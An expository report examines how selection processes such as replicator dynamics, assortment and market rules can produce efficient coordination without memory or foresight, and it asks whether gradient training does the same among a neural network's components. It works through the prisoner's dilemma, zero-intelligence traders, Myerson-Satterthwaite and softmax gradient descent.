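# Efficient coordination among the parts of a neural network through selection instead of foresight

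## The question and its terms

An artificial neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units, called neurons, and adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly one neuron affects another. To train a network, an algorithm runs examples through it, computes a number called the loss, which is high when the output is wrong, and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. After enough of these steps, the network can recognise a face or continue a sentence. No engineer specifies what each part does, yet trained networks contain many parts that work together. For example, a neuron that responds to edges in a picture is useful only if later neurons use the information about edges.

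How separate parties come to work together is an old question in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The best-known answer assumes players who remember the past and value the future, but the parts of a network may do neither. Another answer comes from evolutionary biology, where natural selection produces cooperation among organisms that do not plan. Training resembles natural selection closely enough to raise the question of whether it could do the same inside a network. If it could, two further questions are how good the resulting arrangement is and whether the whole network would then act like a single agent with a single goal.

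In this report, a component is any part of a network that training can change and that affects the output. It can be a single weight, a neuron, a circuit (a group of neurons that together carry out one identifiable computation) or a module (a larger, fairly self-contained block).

### Cooperation between players who meet again

The standard model of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried out on a pair of colleagues in 1950. Two players, who have no way to bind each other, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

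| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two players who each look after their own payoff both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma arises with any payoffs ranked in this order, from highest to lowest: defecting alone, joint cooperation, joint defection, cooperating alone.

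Joint defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no single player gains by changing alone, but it is not efficient. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto efficient, if no change could benefit one party without harming another, and a move from joint defection to joint cooperation would benefit both. The lopsided outcomes in the table, where one player receives 5 and the other nothing, are also efficient, because any change would reduce the exploiter's payoff. When all players receive the same payoff, lopsided outcomes cannot arise, and the efficient outcome is the one with the highest payoff.

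Now suppose the same two players play the game repeatedly. *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham for their game theory course, works through this case with exactly these payoffs. A strategy is now a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, after every possible history of play. One such rule, grim trigger, is to cooperate until someone defects, and then to defect forever. (John Nash had already described it in his comments on a draft of Flood's report.) The players compare present and future payoffs using a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff one round ahead is multiplied by δ, a payoff two rounds ahead by δ², and so on.

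Suppose the partner follows grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. A player who goes on cooperating receives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 at once, and 1 in every later round, since from then on both defect:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

The first sum is at least as large as the second when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.2, the figures are 3.75 and 5.25, so cooperation breaks down. The numerator in the threshold is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from defecting alone and the payoff in a round of punishment. A larger gain from defecting therefore requires more patience. When Jackson and colleagues raise the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9. One can also read δ as the probability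 of another round, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. A threshold of 0.5 then means a game that lasts two rounds on average.

The stream of ones in the second sum depends on memory. In a network, memory is a component's ability to adjust its present behaviour according to how its partners behaved earlier. Grim trigger needs at least enough memory to register whether a defection has ever occurred. If the partner has no memory and plays the same sequence of moves whatever happens, defection gains 2 in every round in which the partner cooperates and 1 in every other round, with no later loss. Defection is then the better choice however patient the player is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran, where unconditional defection does best against strategies that don't depend on the history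 of play.

Patience is the weight that a player gives to later payoffs, here δ. If δ is zero, the comparison is only 5 against 3, even if the partner remembers perfectly. Foresight is choosing an action now because of its expected effect on later payoffs. A player may have foresight without patience, foreseeing the punishment clearly but not caring about it. The calculation above needs both, because the player has to compare the two sums before making a move.

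The game must also have no known last round. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, because there is no later round in which they can be punished. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, the threat of punishment can't deter them in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Memory, patience and an open future make the efficient outcome stable, but they do not ensure that players reach it. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, at any discount factor. Results known as folk theorems imply that sufficiently patient players can sustain, as a Nash equilibrium, joint cooperation in any fraction of the rounds from none to all. Economists have also shown that when each side holds private information, even far-sighted bargainers can miss deals that would benefit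 both.

### What a component can remember or expect

Treating a neuron as a player in a game is a modelling choice that researchers have made for practical reasons. *Game-Theoretic Gradient Control for Robust Neural Network Training* (2025) treats neurons as agents that contribute to a collective result, in order to make networks less sensitive to noise. In *Formalizing Anthropomorphism*, Zinkevich and Schuurmans (2017) described the training of a network as a game in which imaginary agents choose the weights of each layer. Other agents choose straight-line approximations to the activation functions, the fixed rules by which neurons turn inputs into outputs. These agents have goals and moves in the game, although the activation functions they represent never change. Zinkevich and Schuurmans report a proof that every minimum of the loss, local or global, is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

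They also warn that anyone can explain yesterday's weather by supposing that the north wind has a mind, but predicting tomorrow's takes meteorology. They think the game is worth writing down because of the mathematical link between minima and equilibria. Calling a neuron a "player" or saying that it "defects" does not imply that it has a mind.

Whether the repeated-game argument applies to components depends on the timescale. The shorter of the two relevant timescales is the forward pass, a single run from input to output during which the weights stay fixed. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies its activation function and passes on the result. In a plain feed-forward network, where signals travel in one direction only, a neuron stores nothing about how its neighbours behaved on the previous input, so it could not carry out grim trigger, which requires remembering a defection.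 It also does not compare a payoff now with a payoff later.

The long timescale is training, over which the algorithm changes the weights between one pass and the next. A component's past partners affect it during training, because the correction to each weight depends on what the rest of the network was doing at the time. But this influence differs from a rule such as "cooperate unless the other has defected". The component comes out of training with one way of responding to its inputs. Standard training produces that response from errors it has already measured, and does not calculate how the other components will have changed a thousand steps later. A neuron may take part in billions of passes alongside the same neighbours, yet contain nothing that connects one pass with another.

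Whether one component can respond to what another did earlier depends on the network's design. Language models mostly use the transformer, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and lets the computation at each position read internal results from earlier positions. A component that reads those results could in principle react to what another component did a few words before. Whole networks do show this sort of memory. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against a wide variety of partners came to adapt to a partner from the record of the current interaction alone, with no change in their weights. This made each agent open to pressure from the other, and the mutual pressure pushed them towards cooperation. But those agents are complete trained networks with a history of play to work from, while a neuron inside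 one of them receives only what its inputs carry, which need not include any record of the neurons beside it.

Foresight is harder to rule out by inspection, because language models do prepare for words they have not yet reached. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, propose two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is of no use there but will help at a later one. Under breadcrumbs, the results that help most at the present position also happen to be the ones later positions need. The loss for a text adds up the errors at all its positions, so ordinary training adjusts early computations partly to reduce later errors. Wu and colleagues removed that part of the adjustment and compared the resulting models with ordinary ones.

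The ordinary model did much better than the altered one on an artificial task. Each model saw a series of random numbers and occasionally had to give a sum of sines computed from the previous ten. A small model can do this well only if it computes each sine as the number arrives and stores it. When the sum was required at one position in a hundred, the ordinary model had a normalised loss of 0.096 and the altered one 1.10, not far from the 1.26 that a model scores by always answering zero. At that rate roughly nine in ten of the stored sines are never used in an answer, yet the model still learned to store them under ordinary training. On natural text, small models such as GPT-2 showed little pre-caching, which favours the breadcrumbs account, though pre-caching mattered more in a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters.

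The neurons that hold the sine only do arithmetic on their inputs in the forward pass, although storing a value that will probably never be requested looks very much like patience. The training algorithm weighed present error against later error by summing them with equal weight. One could say that this sum has a discount factor of one up to the end of the text and zero beyond it.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed the internal states of trained models into a small set of codes and measured how much the codes from before the output reveal about what comes later. The early states held information about tokens well beyond the next one when the task required looking far ahead, but mostly about the next token when only local grammar mattered. The models also retained some information about correct continuations that they did not produce.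 The researchers use their measure for comparisons within one setting, not as a direct measure of planning. It describes large collections of internal states on average, so a model that looks ahead in this sense could still consist of neurons that do not look ahead.

### Selection in place of foresight

Selection is a process in which variants that do better under some measure gain share or influence, whether or not anything plans for it. In the evolutionary version of the prisoner's dilemma, members of a population play one another, and those with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves. An equation called the replicator dynamics describes how each variant's share of the population then changes. No player has to predict anything, because selection depends on payoffs already received, whereas foresight depends on payoffs a player expects. The variants that remain in the population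 are the record of past success.

The counterpart of selection in a network is training pressure, the tendency of a training procedure to strengthen what lowers the loss or raises the reward. Ordinary training adjusts a single network, with no population and no copying, so the claim that it selects among components in more than a loose sense needs its own argument. It is also unclear whether a component has anything like a payoff separate from its neighbours'. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that the players' interests partly conflict, whereas the loss is a single number for the whole network.

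An equilibrium also isn't guaranteed to be a good solution. In the game that Zinkevich and Schuurmans describe, poor local minima of the loss are Nash equilibria, just as the global minimum is, and they point out that finding the global minimum is computationally intractable in general.

### Coherence, another equilibrium, or neither

Suppose training does get the components to work together. The network as a whole then chooses one answer over another or, if it controls something, one action over another. Those choices could follow one of three patterns.

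One sense of coherence is expected-utility coherence. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. Choices are coherent in this sense if they can all be described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function. Suppose a system holds item A and will pay a dollar to swap A for B, a dollar to swap B for C, and a dollar to swap C for A. After three trades it holds A again, is three dollars poorer, and is willing to repeat the same trades. No utility function fits these choices, since B would have to rank above A, C above B, and A above C. Decision theorists have used such cases to build a group of results called the coherence theorems, though critics dispute how far the theorems apply.

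Another possible result is a different equilibrium, in which the components settle into a stable arrangement but their joint choices follow no single utility function. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a committee that orders pizza and changes its order only by unanimous consent. One member wants pepperoni and is indifferent to mushrooms; the other wants mushrooms and is indifferent to pepperoni. The committee will therefore refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one. No single ranking of the toppings is consistent with both refusals. If the committee ranked one topping higher, it would accept a swap to that topping, and if it ranked them equally, it would swap freely whenever the swap cost nothing. Still, nobody can take the committee's money by leading it through a cycle of trades. Wentworth's large-scale example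 is financial markets, where what a market as a whole will hold depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, which depends in turn on past trades.

In the remaining case, the components have not settled when training ends. They might push one another back and forth for as long as training lasts, or engineers might stop the run while the weights are still moving, as they often do when the computing budget runs out. The finished network could then make money-losing circular choices on some inputs and sensible ones on others, and no stable division of influence among its parts would account for the difference.

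## How selection can produce cooperation without foresight

### Selection in the prisoner's dilemma

The equation behind the replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker wrote down in 1978, applies to a large population in which each individual plays one fixed strategy and its offspring inherit that strategy:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, fᵢ is the average payoff to that strategy, and f̄ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy gains share when it earns more than the average and loses share when it earns less. Payoffs depend on the mix of strategies in the population, so a strategy that does well while it is rare may do badly once it is common. The equation has no term for mutation, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, and selection in this form can only change the shares of strategies that already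 exist.

Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let x be the share of cooperators. If individuals meet at random, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and gets 3, and otherwise gets nothing, which averages 3x. A defector gets 5 with probability x and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 4x. The cooperators' payoff advantage is therefore

3x − (1 + 4x) = −(1 + x).

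This is negative at every share, so cooperators die out from any starting mix that includes defectors. If nine individuals in ten cooperate at the start and offspring are strictly proportional to payoff, 31% cooperate after five generations and fewer than 1% after eight. Over the same period the average payoff, which is 1 + 3x − x², falls from 2.89 to barely above 1. The average drops in every generation even though individuals with above-average payoffs leave more offspring, so selection on its own does not move a population towards what is best for its members.

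A related concept describes where such a process can come to rest. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973, as a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once everyone plays it. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to A when it plays against B. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, one of two conditions holds:

- E(A, A) > E(B, A), or
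- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B).

A rare newcomer meets almost only residents, so the first condition compares how newcomers and residents do against a resident. If they tie, the second compares how they do in the few encounters with newcomers. Defection meets the first condition because, against a defector, a defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets 0. Cooperation meets neither because, against a cooperator, a defector gets 5 and another cooperator gets only 3. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it, and the replicator dynamics return to it after a small disturbance, but it can still be inefficient.

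Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, state as a general rule that natural selection promotes costly help only when an additional mechanism is present. The simplest such mechanism is for individuals to meet non-randomly.

### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

Assortment is the tendency of like strategies to meet each other more often than chance would bring about. Suppose that with probability r an individual meets its own type for certain, and with probability 1 − r it meets someone drawn at random. A cooperator now averages 3[r + (1 − r)x], and a defector averages r + (1 − r)(1 + 4x). Subtracting the second from the first gives the cooperators' advantage:

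3r − 1 − (1 − r)x.

When r is zero, this advantage is −(1 + x), the same as under random meeting. When cooperators are very rare, x is close to zero and the advantage is about 3r − 1, so they can invade a population of defectors if r is above 1/3. A rare cooperator then gets 3 from other cooperators often enough to beat the 1 that defectors get from one another. When nearly everyone cooperates, x is close to one and the advantage is about 4r − 2, which is positive only if r is above 1/2.

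Between those two values the strategies coexist. Cooperators increase until their advantage shrinks to zero, which happens when their share of the population reaches (3r − 1)/(1 − r). At r = 0.4 a third of the population cooperates, and both types average a payoff of 1.8. At r = 0.45 the share is about 64% and the payoff is 2.4. These mixes are stable, even though the average payoff is below the 3 that universal cooperation would bring. Selection produces universal cooperation only when r is at least 1/2.

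The biologist W. D. Hamilton had derived a condition of this kind for help among relatives in the 1960s. *Evolution of Cooperation*, which combines his idea with reciprocity in one set of games, gives it as r > c/b, where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient and r their genetic relatedness. Sterile worker ants leave no offspring, but they spread the genes they share with the queen by helping her. For a rare inherited strategy, relatedness acts as the r in the calculation above, because a full sibling of a carrier has the strategy with probability of about one half, far more often than a stranger does.

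Hamilton's rule has one threshold, while the prisoner's dilemma above has two, because the rule applies when helping lowers the helper's payoff by a fixed amount c and raises the recipient's by a fixed amount b, whatever the other party does. If joint cooperation gave each player 4 instead of 3, cooperating would always lower a player's own payoff by 1 and raise the partner's by 4, so both thresholds would be c/b = 1/4. With joint cooperation at 3, two cooperators get less than the sum of their separate contributions, which raises both thresholds by different amounts.

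The calculation only requires that offspring stay near one another, or that some other arrangement brings similar individuals together. A cooperator does not need to recognise its own kind or reason that its partner will probably do as it does. Decision theorists dispute whether such a correlation gives a reasoning player grounds to cooperate.

### Which mechanisms need memory

In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak sorted explanations for the evolution of cooperation into five mechanisms, each with a condition on costs and benefits. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* examines which of the five could operate inside a tumour, where cells do not plan. The mechanisms differ in whether they would require a component of a network to have memory.

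| Mechanism | How cooperators come to benefit | Nowak's condition | Memory of past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | The same two individuals meet again | Chance of another round > c/b | Needed |
| Indirect reciprocity | Individuals known to help receive help | Chance of knowing a reputation > c/b | Needed, in the form of reputation |
| Kin selection | Helper and recipient are relatives | Relatedness > c/b | Not needed |
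| Network reciprocity | Cooperators form clusters | b/c > number of neighbours | Not needed |
| Group selection | Groups of cooperators outcompete other groups | b/c > 1 + group size/number of groups | Not needed |

Direct reciprocity is the mechanism closest to the repeated game, and it shows how selection can replace foresight there. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose tit-for-tat competes with unconditional defection, and each round has a 0.9 chance of leading to another. As in the calculation for grim trigger, two tit-for-tat players average 30 each, and a defector who meets one averages 14. The tit-for-tat player in that pair averages 9, and two defectors average 10 each. If players meet at random and a share x of them play tit-for-tat, the average payoff of tit-for-tat exceeds that of defection by 17x − 1, so selection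 increases tit-for-tat once more than one player in seventeen uses it.

Tit-for-tat can hold out against defectors when the chance of another round is above 0.5. This is the same number as the patience threshold, although no player in this population weighs later payoffs. Evolution replaces foresight here, but tit-for-tat still needs memory, as grim trigger does.

Tit-for-tat is also less secure than its advantage at high shares suggests. Unconditional cooperators do exactly as well among tit-for-tat players as those players do, and the tie-breaking condition doesn't exclude them either. They can therefore spread by chance, and defectors can exploit the population once they are common. Defection remains evolutionarily stable, and tit-for-tat disappears when its share is below one in seventeen. More generally, selection may settle on the worse of two stable outcomes.

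A little assortment removes that barrier. If players meet their own type with an extra probability of more than 1/21, even very rare tit-for-tat players do better than defectors, because a long run of cooperation earns them far more than the single point they lose to a defector in the first round. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, divide the five mechanisms the same way by examining payoffs. In their analysis, the two kinds of reciprocity reduce only the temptation to exploit a cooperator, while kinship, group competition and network structure also reduce the risk of cooperating with a defector, which is the risk a newcomer among defectors faces.

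*Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018) uses simulations to show how much reciprocity depends on memory. Direct reciprocity came to dominate indirect reciprocity in the simulated networks when its memory was unlimited. When its memory was flawed, strategies that relied on reputation could take over and sustain cooperation. The most successful of these used closed triads, in which two partners share a contact. A shared contact can thus make up for a player's own faulty record, but cooperation still requires some record of past behavior.

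Selection can produce cooperation without foresight when players have fixed neighbours. In 1992, Nowak and Robert May put players of the prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. As *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* describes the model, each player interacts only with its four or eight immediate neighbours, then copies the strategy of whichever player nearby scored highest. The moves a strategy prescribes never depend on how a neighbour behaved before.

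Suppose each player has four neighbours, the payoffs are those used here, and a solid block of cooperators faces a solid block of defectors along a straight line. A cooperator on the line has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, and scores 9. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones, and scores 5 + 3 = 8. The defectors on the line copy the higher-scoring cooperators, so the cooperating block advances by a row. But a lone defector inside the block, surrounded by cooperators, scores 20, which no cooperator can match, so its four neighbours copy it. The outcome therefore depends on how the two types are arranged as well as how many there are, and Nowak and May found patterns in which both persisted, shifting about the grid indefinitely.

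In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found that when each player in such a network has k neighbours and the game has only a small effect on reproduction, selection favours cooperation if b/c > k. With four neighbours, help must be worth more than four times what the helper gives up. Adding neighbours makes the condition harder to meet and the network more like a population that mixes at random.

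The condition also depends on how players replace one another. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) compares two procedures on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Under birth-death updating, an individual reproduces with a probability that rises with its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Selection never favours cooperation under this procedure, whatever the starting arrangement. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies first and its neighbours compete for the empty place, and selection can favour cooperation. A neighbour who receives help under birth-death updating becomes more likely to reproduce, and its offspring may well replace the helper. Under death-birth updating, the rivals for a place are mostly two steps apart, while help reaches only immediate neighbours.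 Clustering alone is therefore not sufficient, because cooperators gain nothing from it when they are helping their closest competitors. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends such conditions to networks whose connections differ in strength, using an effective number of neighbours in place of k.

Mechanisms with and without memory are harder to tell apart when connections can change. In the model of Wu, Zhou and colleagues, individuals either imitate a partner or adjust their social ties. If ties to defectors break more easily than ties between cooperators, the pattern of connections comes to reflect past behavior, even though no individual remembers anything.

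### Traders with zero intelligence

Rules of exchange can produce nearly efficient results even when the participants have no memory or foresight and no selection acts on them. The best-known demonstration is *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993), which replaced the human traders in an experimental market with programs that submit random prices.

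The market was a double auction, in which buyers make bids, sellers make asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Each buyer has a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. A trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines only how they split it. Allocative efficiency is the total gain from all trades as a percentage of the largest possible total.

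Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the idea came out of a class on program trading. Twelve students, six as buyers and six as sellers, first traded by keyboard, and prices soon settled near the range of $82 to $86 where supply and demand met. The students then wrote programs to trade in their place and asked their teacher for one to compete against. Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. Sunder sums it up as "no maximization, no memory, no learning, no natural selection, and no arbitrage". A market of twelve copies reached an efficiency of around 99%, virtually the same as the human market. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for the error in their software and found many bugs, but none changed the result.

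Their published experiments covered five markets with different supply and demand. Besides the constrained programs, which never offered to trade at a loss, Gode and Sunder ran unconstrained ones that could name any price at all. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies, in per cent:

| Market | Random, unconstrained | Random, no losses | Human |
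|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Second | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Third | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Fourth | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Fifth | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

In the fourth market, the programs captured less than half of the possible gains without the ban on losses and nearly all of them with it. In the fifth, the constrained programs did better than the people.

Sunder explains the result through three ways in which a market can lose efficiency. One is that traders make trades that destroy value, which the ban on losses prevents. Another is that they fail to agree on a price even though a good trade exists. Suppose a buyer values the good at 1, a seller's cost is 0, and both draw prices at random between 0 and 1. The buyer's first bid is at least as high as the seller's first ask half the time. If they can draw again after each failure, the chance of a deal rises to 75%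 after two rounds and 97% after five, so repetition here replaces skill at bargaining.

The remaining loss occurs when a low-value buyer gets a unit instead of a higher-value buyer, or a high-cost seller displaces a lower-cost one. Giving priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask limits this loss. The further a buyer's value is below the right buyer's, the more efficiency is lost if that buyer gets the unit, but the less likely they are to bid enough to get it. In a simple model with a single good trade and unlimited competition from the wrong traders, Sunder puts the lower limit on expected efficiency at 81%. With neither price priority nor binding bids, expected efficiency could fall to zero.

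The details of the rules therefore matter a great deal, even among random traders. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the 1993 results and traces them to a previously unnoticed assumption about traders drawing new prices after a trade.

Critics have mostly attacked a second claim of Gode and Sunder's, that prices converge to the equilibrium between supply and demand. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and concluded that the original results were artefacts of the experimental set-up. Trades occur only where random bids and random asks overlap, so the average price is close to equilibrium only if the prices in that overlap are spread symmetrically around it, as Cliff (2008) later explained in the lecture slides *Market-Based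 Systems*. A flat supply or demand curve is enough to break the symmetry (*Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, 2019). Cliff and Bruten therefore gave their traders a simple learning rule that raises or lowers the profit margin after each event in the market. These traders behaved much more like humans, and in some markets their profits differed from the equilibrium profits by only about a tenth as much as the random traders' profits did.

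*A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites a finding by Othman that the analytical basis of this critique is incorrect, and a longer review of the debate that favours Gode and Sunder. But an example in the same paper has an average price of 0.438, where the competitive price is 0.52. The efficiency figures hold either way, because the price only divides the gain from a trade and doesn't change its size, and Cliff and Bruten agreed that the market mechanism plays a major part in those figures.

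In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat dispute the efficiency claim itself. They conclude that the ban on losses describes the traders' behaviour, since it means they accept only trades that leave them no worse off. Gode and Sunder describe the ban as a budget constraint that the market enforces, but an organiser has no reason to stop a buyer from bringing more money than the good is worth to her, and doesn't know what it is worth to her anyway. The unconstrained programs did badly under the same auction rules, so the rules can't alone explain the efficiency.

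That seems right, but it only narrows the result. A trader that refuses losses needs to know its own value or cost, but it does not need to remember earlier rounds, anticipate later ones or learn. The programmers wrote that refusal into the simulated traders, so the experiments leave open where it would otherwise come from.

### One buyer and one seller

A theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) appears to contradict this. It concerns one seller, who owns a single object, and one buyer. Each knows their own value for the object but only the probabilities of the other's possible values, and either might value it more. The theorem shows that no trading procedure can meet all four of these requirements: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, each party does best by acting on their true value, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider contributes money.

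The difficulty is that getting honest reports requires an outside subsidy. If the buyer's payment depends on the value she reports, she gains by reporting a lower one. To prevent this, the procedure can charge her the seller's cost, which she doesn't influence. For the same reason, it must pay the seller the buyer's value. The buyer then pays the lower figure and the seller receives the higher one, so an outsider has to supply the difference, which is the entire gain from the trade.

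When each party regards the other's value as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, one can work out the size of the loss. Call the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be 1/6. The best procedure that needs no outside money makes the trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The density of a gap of size d is 1 − d, so the expected gain is

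∫ d(1 − d) dd, taken from 1/4 to 1, which equals 9/64.

Dividing by 1/6 gives 27/32, or about 84% of the possible gains. A simple procedure can reach this maximum. Both parties submit sealed offers, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is higher. In the equilibrium that reaches the maximum, a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 asks for about 0.58, so they miss a trade that would have been worth 0.1 to them together.

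Two random traders with the same value and cost would eventually make that trade if rounds were free and unlimited, even though their prices cross in only about one round in sixty. So these traders, who have no intelligence, would do better than the best that strategic traders can achieve.

The random traders' efficiency does not contradict the theorem, which covers only outcomes in which nobody can gain by behaving differently. Random traders could gain by exploiting their private information, but they don't. Suppose the buyer's value is 1 and the seller, with a cost of 0, draws random asks. A buyer who bids 0.1 in every round will still get the object, after ten rounds on average, and will pay no more than 0.1 for it. A trader who looked for such opportunities would find them, and if both sides held out in this way, the efficiency would be lost.

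The number of competitors matters more for human traders, who do look for an advantage. Gresik and Satterthwaite explain that private information encourages opportunism in small markets but causes less inefficiency as the market grows. A single trader among many has hardly any effect on the price, and so has little reason to misstate a value. That helps explain how people could reach 99% in a market of twelve, when a lone pair with private values could expect at most 84% on average. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the theorem itself depends on assuming a dollar is worth the same to a trader whatever else happens. If the traders are risk-averse enough, for instance, two privately informed parties can trade efficiently.

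The efficiency of random traders might therefore not last if selection acted on the traders themselves. A 1990 tournament at the Santa Fe Institute offers some evidence. About thirty programs competed in double auctions for prizes proportional to their profits. The winner, by Todd Kaplan, waited while others negotiated, then took the deal once the bid and ask were close. John Rust and colleagues, who reported on the tournament, also let the more profitable programs become more numerous over time. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, Kaplan's program did best while the types were about equally common. As it became the majority, overall efficiency fell because few traders were left to do the negotiating it depended on, and the population fluctuated repeatedly.

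## In what sense training selects among the parts of a network

Ordinary training has no population and copies nothing, but one training rule changes the influence of a network's parts exactly as the replicator equation changes the shares of strategies. Engineers more often use rules that differ from the replicator equation in ways that affect which parts end up large.

### The exact case

Suppose a network's output is a weighted average of what several components produce. Component i has the share pᵢ, and the shares are positive and add up to one. The derivative ∂L/∂pᵢ measures how quickly the loss L rises as that share grows, so its negative can serve as the component's fitness:

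fᵢ = −∂L/∂pᵢ.

A component is fit in this sense if giving it more influence would lower the loss.

A rule called exponentiated gradient descent multiplies every share by a factor that rises with fitness, then rescales the shares so that they still add up to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ exp(ηfᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(ηfⱼ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. When η is small, exp(ηfᵢ) is close to 1 + ηfᵢ and the sum in the denominator is close to 1 + ηf̄, where f̄ is the average fitness weighted by share. The change in each share is then approximately

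ηpᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Dividing by η and letting the steps shrink towards zero gives dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), the replicator equation.

Under this rule, the loss falls at a rate equal to the variance of fitness across the components, so it never rises. The same equation lowered the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. The results differ because here every component's fitness is a derivative of the same loss.

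*Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) describes the geometry behind the match. When the fitnesses are the derivatives of a single function, the replicator equation follows the steepest ascent of that function, provided that distance is measured with each squared change in a share divided by the share itself. By this measure, a change from 1% to 2% is about seven times as long as a change from 50% to 51%.

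### What ordinary gradient descent adds

Programs that need shares usually store a score zᵢ for each component and convert the scores into shares with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If each score adds up its component's fitness over time, so that dzᵢ/dt = fᵢ, the shares again follow the replicator equation. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) describes replicator dynamics as accumulated payoffs passed through softmax. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) connects the same equation to Hedge, a standard algorithm for repeated decisions.

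Ordinary gradient descent instead moves each score according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that score. A change in zᵢ affects the loss only through the shares, and it hardly affects the shares when pᵢ is close to zero. The chain rule gives

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Subtracting f̄ from the growth of every score would not affect the shares, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. This rule therefore differs from the exact case only in the factor pᵢ, which makes a score grow faster if its component is already large.

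The effect is considerable. Take two components, the better of which has a constant fitness advantage of 1 and a share p. Under the replicator equation its share grows at the rate p(1 − p), and under gradient descent on the scores at the rate 2p²(1 − p)². The time it needs to reach a share of one half depends on where it starts:

| Starting share of the better component | Replicator equation | Gradient descent on softmax scores |
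|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

A starting value ten times smaller adds 2.3 units of time under the replicator equation, but makes the wait eight or nine times as long under gradient descent.

The extra factor can also make a worse component grow faster than a better one for a while. Suppose three components have shares of 5%, 35% and 60% and fitnesses of 1, 0.8 and 0, so the average fitness is 0.33. Under the replicator equation, the first component grows fastest in proportion to its size. Under gradient descent on the scores, the second component's score rises about five times as fast as the first's.

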